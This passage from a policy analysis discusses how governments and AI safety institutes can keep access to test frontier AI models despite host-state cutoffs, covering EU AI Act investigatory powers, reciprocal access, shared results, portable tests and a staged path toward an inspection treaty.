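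There is some interest in such an exchange. Canada's summary of a November meeting between Prime Minister Mark Carney and President Xi said they had agreed to strengthen cooperation, though it named no mechanism or timetable. EconoTimes' *Carney Calls for Global AI Governance After Xi Jinping Talks* (2026), relaying an AFP report, adds that Carney proposed monitoring methods and shared lessons from AI incidents.

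The choice would change if Washington and Beijing agreed to limit how they develop AI. Each could then gain a lead by cheating, so neither could put much trust in the other's unverified test scores. They would need a treaty-based agency with inspectors in both countries. Because both would have developers open to inspection, a government that expelled the inspectors would no longer be able to check the other's developers. An agency of American allies would lack this advantage.

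### Access as a condition of sale

The EU's AI Act is the main example of legally required access. Under Article 91, the European Commission can require documents and information from a developer. In each request, the Commission must state the legal basis, purpose and deadline, and warn of possible fines, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. If the answers are insufficient, Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can request access through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code.

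Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) lists fines among the AI Office's powers. The Act caps the fine for a developer that refuses access at €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with €50 billion in turnover could owe up to €1.5 billion. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) notes that the Commission can also restrict, withdraw or recall a model in extreme cases.

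Before these powers took effect in August 2026, the Commission had to wait for companies to offer access. In the spring, OpenAI offered it access to GPT-5.5 Cyber without being asked. At that point the Commission had met with Anthropic four or five times about Mythos and still had no access to it, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests at the end of August. One set covered security, outside evaluations and monitoring of models already on the market. The other asked more than 30 companies about copyright and training data. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) notes that the Commission did not name the companies or their countries, but the news site Arab48 reported in October that some were Chinese. Market law can therefore reach developers in more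 than one host state, though it isn't clear whether the Chinese companies received the safety questions.

DN's *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic* reports that all the companies had answered the safety requests by early November. The Commission then asked OpenAI and Anthropic which models had caused the summer's incidents and how they had changed their practices. It has not announced an evaluation under Article 92. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, summarises an open letter from campaigners, researchers and two members of the European Parliament who want the Commission to move on to evaluations and, if necessary, fines. They also want the EU to build the capacity to check developers' claims about their computing and test results. Requests under Article 91 have therefore produced answers within weeks, but nobody yet knows how a developer would respond to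 a demand under Article 92.

Access may also be less useful than it sounds. Martino Lena argues that developers still decide what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, and don't have to disclose these as decisions. She proposes a public list of such choices that would show what each developer decided without telling it how to decide. The list would make it easier for the Commission to compare companies and would expose few secrets.

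A host state can get round a law of this kind by restricting a model to domestic users. When Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations, the Commission would have struggled to argue that the company had put it on the European market. The law works best for models that the host state lets companies sell abroad. For those, it gives the Commission much more than a customer account would, and it makes a long ban on foreign access expensive, because American companies could lose European sales. But a developer facing a formal US order would probably leave the European market for a while rather than break American law.

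The law also reduces developers' goodwill. They already hesitate to show a regulator what they show AISI, and they may answer each question as narrowly as their lawyers allow. Secrets can also leak through the documents and any outside experts. If a small country copied the law alone, a developer could simply stop selling there, but ten middle powers with the same clause would be harder to ignore.

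### Other ways to make withdrawal expensive

Under reciprocal access, each side lets the other test its models or see its results. It would work best between governments that both have frontier developers, which today means the United States and China. US allies have less to offer, but some of what they have is useful to the Americans. Britain's AISI, for example, could give CAISI its private test questions and full logs on the condition that the rest of the US government doesn't block British testing.

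The exchange would slightly increase the risk of leaks, because each institute would hold some of the other's material. Using it as a threat would do more harm. If AISI stopped sending results during a dispute, both countries would know less about dangerous models, and American officials might conclude that the British were unreliable. The threat might make a casual request less likely, but a determined White House could put up with losing the results.

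Agreements with several American developers protect against one company's decision, but not against an order that covers them all. Mint reported that when AISI lacked access to Mythos 5.1, it still had early access to some other leading models.

Signing with developers in other countries would help more. Washington can't cancel the access a French or Chinese developer gives AISI. If AISI lost access to American models, it could keep its staff in practice on these other models and compare the American ones with them when access returned. But the other models are weaker, at least for now, and American developers may trust AISI less if it also works closely with a Chinese competitor. Separate teams and computers for each developer would reduce that risk, but a small institute might not be able to afford them.

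### What a host state can't take back

The easiest protection against an order that stops a test early is to share results as testers produce them. If an order ends a 20-business-day test on the twelfth day, partners who received the institute's scores every evening keep more than half of the work. Had the institute waited for the final report, they might get nothing, particularly if the order also restricts what it can send abroad.

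Early results are more likely to be wrong because testers may not yet have noticed mistakes such as the misconfigured network in AISI's December test, so partners should treat daily scores as provisional. Testers should still withhold working jailbreaks until the developer has fixed the vulnerability. A host state can't take back scores that several governments already have, but it can still stop those governments from testing the next model.

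Institutes can also write tests that work on any model, then use results from closed models to prepare for open-weight ones. Open models now trail closed ones on cyber tasks by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, according to the AI Security Institute (AISI). If the current lag applied, an open model would be able to take over AISI's simulated company network between about January and April 2027, counting from GPT-6 Astra's release in early September 2026. AISI measured the lag on other tasks, so these dates are only a rough guide, but a government without any early access could use them to plan its defences.

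This does almost no harm to goodwill. The main leak is from institutes to developers, because a developer can record private test questions when an institute sends them to a released model. Institutes should reserve some questions for models they run on their own machines.

A host state could still tell its own developers not to publish weights, but it would have trouble stopping people from using weights they had already downloaded. According to Solicitors Journal, US export controls on strong encryption failed in the 1990s once the software was freely available around the world. The comparison is imperfect because the largest models need a data centre to run, but most governments can rent one.

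A host government that guards the computers running an American model on its territory might still lose the current model after a cutoff, even though hosting outside the United States would seem to offer the strongest protection. The developer could encrypt the weights and release the key from California each day, so the machines would stop being useful the day after a cutoff order. If the host government also held the key, it would effectively hold the weights, which developers would almost certainly refuse to allow.

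A host state would also have strong reason to withhold its next model from a government that had seized the last one. Foreign computers make more sense for the institute's part of the work, so it should keep its simulated networks, test questions and logs on its own machines and connect them to whichever model it can access.

An institute can start with shared results and portable tests, since neither needs Washington's consent. A law on market access is worth adding if the market is large. Hosting the weights abroad would help secure access, but the added harm from a leak would outweigh that benefit.

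### From bilateral agreements to a treaty in stages

Governments could treat the four designs as stages. Institutes would first sign agreements with developers, then pool their results, then set up a common roster of inspectors, and finally write the arrangement into a treaty.

Belfield, who also proposes an agency that grows in phases, argues that early institutions create pressure to close loopholes, harmonise standards and stop free riding. Some of this has already happened on a small scale, when the Network's first joint exercise exposed scoring errors and its members went on to write common rules. A developer whose secrets have been safe with one institute for three years also has less reason to fear a second institute that follows the same rules.

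Voluntary promises can also lead to deeper access. According to ITPro, OpenAI named four outside evaluators on 16 November, seven weeks after signing the White House accord, and said the programme supported its commitments under the accord. OpenAI's chief executive had already promised something similar before the signing, so the accord was probably only part of the reason.

The argument against proceeding in stages is that partial success can satisfy the people whose pressure is needed to reach the next stage. A government with early access has less to gain from a common right and may fear losing that access if it asks for one. In the same September letter that acknowledged the loss of Mythos 5.1, AISI's director told Parliament that its "trusted relationships" still let it test models that represented "industry-wide capability jumps". That description was fair, but it was also reassuring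 at a time when MPs might have asked for firmer guarantees. Developers can also cite voluntary tests as proof that no law is needed.

The history of nuclear inspections supports both sides. The International Atomic Energy Agency began with modest checks and later gained stronger powers, so starting small did not prevent tougher inspections. But the Additional Protocol, which strengthened inspections, came in 1997, some 40 years after the agency opened. Trust and experience made the stronger rules workable, but governments adopted them only after inspectors had suffered the embarrassment of missing a secret weapons programme in Iraq.

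Britain regained its access in October and was still asking the G20 for a compact at the end of November. It is mildly encouraging that access has not made Britain lose interest in wider rules. But the compact may not include a right to test, and Britain's interests differ from its partners' on that right.

On balance, the first two stages are worth carrying out even if the later ones never happen. Bilateral access produces useful findings, and pooled testing spreads them with little extra effort. Moving to inspectors is a much larger step because the host state must admit foreign officials to its companies. Good experience with pooled testing would help, but it probably wouldn't be enough.

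Governments could prepare for that step without American consent by vetting and training inspectors now. The experts on Hungary's proposed EU team could also slow or stop the development of a model they judged too risky, according to 444's *Tanács Zoltán* (2026). That power would make American agreement far less likely. The EU would have a better chance of getting it with a roster of inspectors who can only look and report, and could have them ready when an opportunity came.

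The treaty stage depends on American politics. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and the EU has renewed its push for a global agreement, according to a Financial Times report that Uuk summarises. From January 2027, a friendlier Congress can hold hearings and attach conditions to budgets. But the president can veto a law on foreign access, and only he can submit a treaty to the Senate.

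Governments can keep the early stages from becoming permanent by giving them end dates and conditions. A bilateral agreement could lapse after two years unless the developer lets the institute share its main findings with named partners. A pool could require its members to meet within a month of any withdrawal and decide whether to move to the next stage. Britain will have a convenient opportunity when its memorandum with Google DeepMind ends in about December 2028, a month before the next US president takes office. Britain could make sharing with allies a condition of renewal.
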